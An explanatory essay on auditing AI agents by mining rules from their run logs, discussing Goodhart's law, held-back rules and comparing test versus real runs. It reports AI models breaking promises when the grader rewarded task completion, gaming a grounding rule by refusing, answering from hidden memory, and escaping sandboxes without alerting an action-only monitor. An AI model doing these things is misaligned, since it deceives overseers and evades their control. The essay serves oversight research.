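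Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on invented tasks in which tools do arithmetic. Half of the reward was the compliance score. The rest depended equally on the right answer and on how closely the run matched a correct example. The results on new tasks were:

| Tasks | Compliance before training | Compliance after training | Right answers before | Right answers after |
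|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 tasks with patterns left out of training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| 39 tasks with familiar patterns but new tool names | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark of 360 harder tasks | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

The model improved on patterns left out of training, which suggests that it learned more than fixed sequences of calls. But the experiment used only one small model and artificial tools, and accuracy on one type of task remained at 0% after training.

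### Goodhart's law and mined rules

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. It applies to mined rules because training on a rule adds another possible cause of the behaviour. Suppose that, without such training, 90% of agents that aim to pay the right person check identity before every refund, as do 30% of other agents. By Bayes' rule, finding the identity rule in an agent's log triples the odds that the agent has that aim. If training on the rule raises the two shares to 99% and 96%, finding the rule multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The auditor now has better reason to expect checks in similar conversations, but almost no evidence about what the agent would do if checking stopped being rewarded or the usual tool broke.

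An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows how much a model's behavior can depend on what it thinks will be rewarded. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) reports that the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders value honesty but that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task even by lying. The other learned the reverse. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to edit a file, then found that it could finish the task only by editing it.

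A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Someone who mined only the second set of runs would find that the model keeps its promises 91% of the time. That rule would be accurate for those runs, but it would not show that the model apparently kept its promises because the grader rewarded honesty.

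A score can also rise without serving the rule's purpose. One of Elkoussy and Perez's rules requires every name, file path and number in an answer to appear somewhere in the tools' output. A refusal contains none of these, so it automatically satisfies the rule. When the researchers told models to answer only from evidence they had retrieved, the two larger models improved on this rule mostly by refusing to answer. A prompt caused these refusals, but training on the rule alone would also reward them.

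One could reasonably reply that a shop mainly wants its agent to check identity, whatever the reason. Training an agent to follow rules prevents real mistakes, and in the AgentLTL experiment it came with many more right answers. A developer who avoided training on a good rule just to keep it useful as evidence would have a worse agent and might put customers at risk.

The reply is strongest when the rule covers everything that matters and the agent's work resembles its training. It is weaker when a company wants to give the agent new tools or more freedom, because the company then needs to know what the agent will do where the rule doesn't apply. Elkoussy and Perez call the compliance score "one signal among several rather than a sufficient certification", and point out that an agent can comply perfectly with a harmful procedure.

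### Defences and their limits

An auditor can take events from records that the environment keeps, such as those in the shop's payment system, instead of relying on the agent's account. The AgentLTL experiments show why this helps. Elkoussy and Perez asked models where to find particular functions in public code, and gave them tools to read the files. The largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered correctly in about half of its runs under the ordinary prompt. The tools' output in those correct runs never contained everything the answer mentioned, so the model seems to have relied at least partly on memory, which an auditor could not have detected from the answers alone.

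Records of actions still leave out reasons, and some harmful actions look ordinary. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a UK AISI report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight but is not enough. UK AISI later told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

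To reduce the effect of Goodhart's law, a developer can hold some rules back from training and let the auditor test them afterwards. Researchers have tried this only in part. Elkoussy and Perez held back patterns of tasks, but used the same kinds of rules to score them. The audit of a planted objective came closer because its model exploited flaws held out of its training, which suggested a common purpose. A held-back rule is useful only if it differs enough from the trained ones. An agent trained to check identity before refunds might also check before changing an address because the situations are similar. If the developer sees the results and trains the next version to improve them, the auditor needs new rules.

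Varying the conditions can show what a rule depends on, as it did for o3's promises. Apollo Research and OpenAI changed the model's beliefs through training because a statement in the prompt might have alerted it to the test. However, this meant testing specially trained copies, which may differ from the model in use. The most informative changes for an auditor interested in goals, such as disabling the verification tool or reporting that an earlier match was an error, also make a conversation more unusual and so perhaps easier to recognise as a test.

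The remaining defence is to mine rules separately from runs that look like tests and runs that don't, then compare the two sets using the shuffling test that Cecconi and colleagues used on hospital records. Hsu and Arnesen came closest to trying this, but they compared success rates rather than mined rules. If the shop's agent always checked identity in tests but skipped 5% of checks in real use, an auditor would need about 160 refunds from each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

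Even then, the two lists of rules might differ because real customers ask for different things. The auditor could control for this by replaying real conversations and adding signs of a test to a random half. Sorting runs by whether the agent mentions a test would be less reliable, because an odd request could both make the agent suspicious and change how it responds. The comparison also needs some runs in which the agent doesn't suspect a test. If it suspects one in nearly every run, as Mythos 5.2 apparently did, adding more signs may change nothing, and the lists could match even if the agent behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching.
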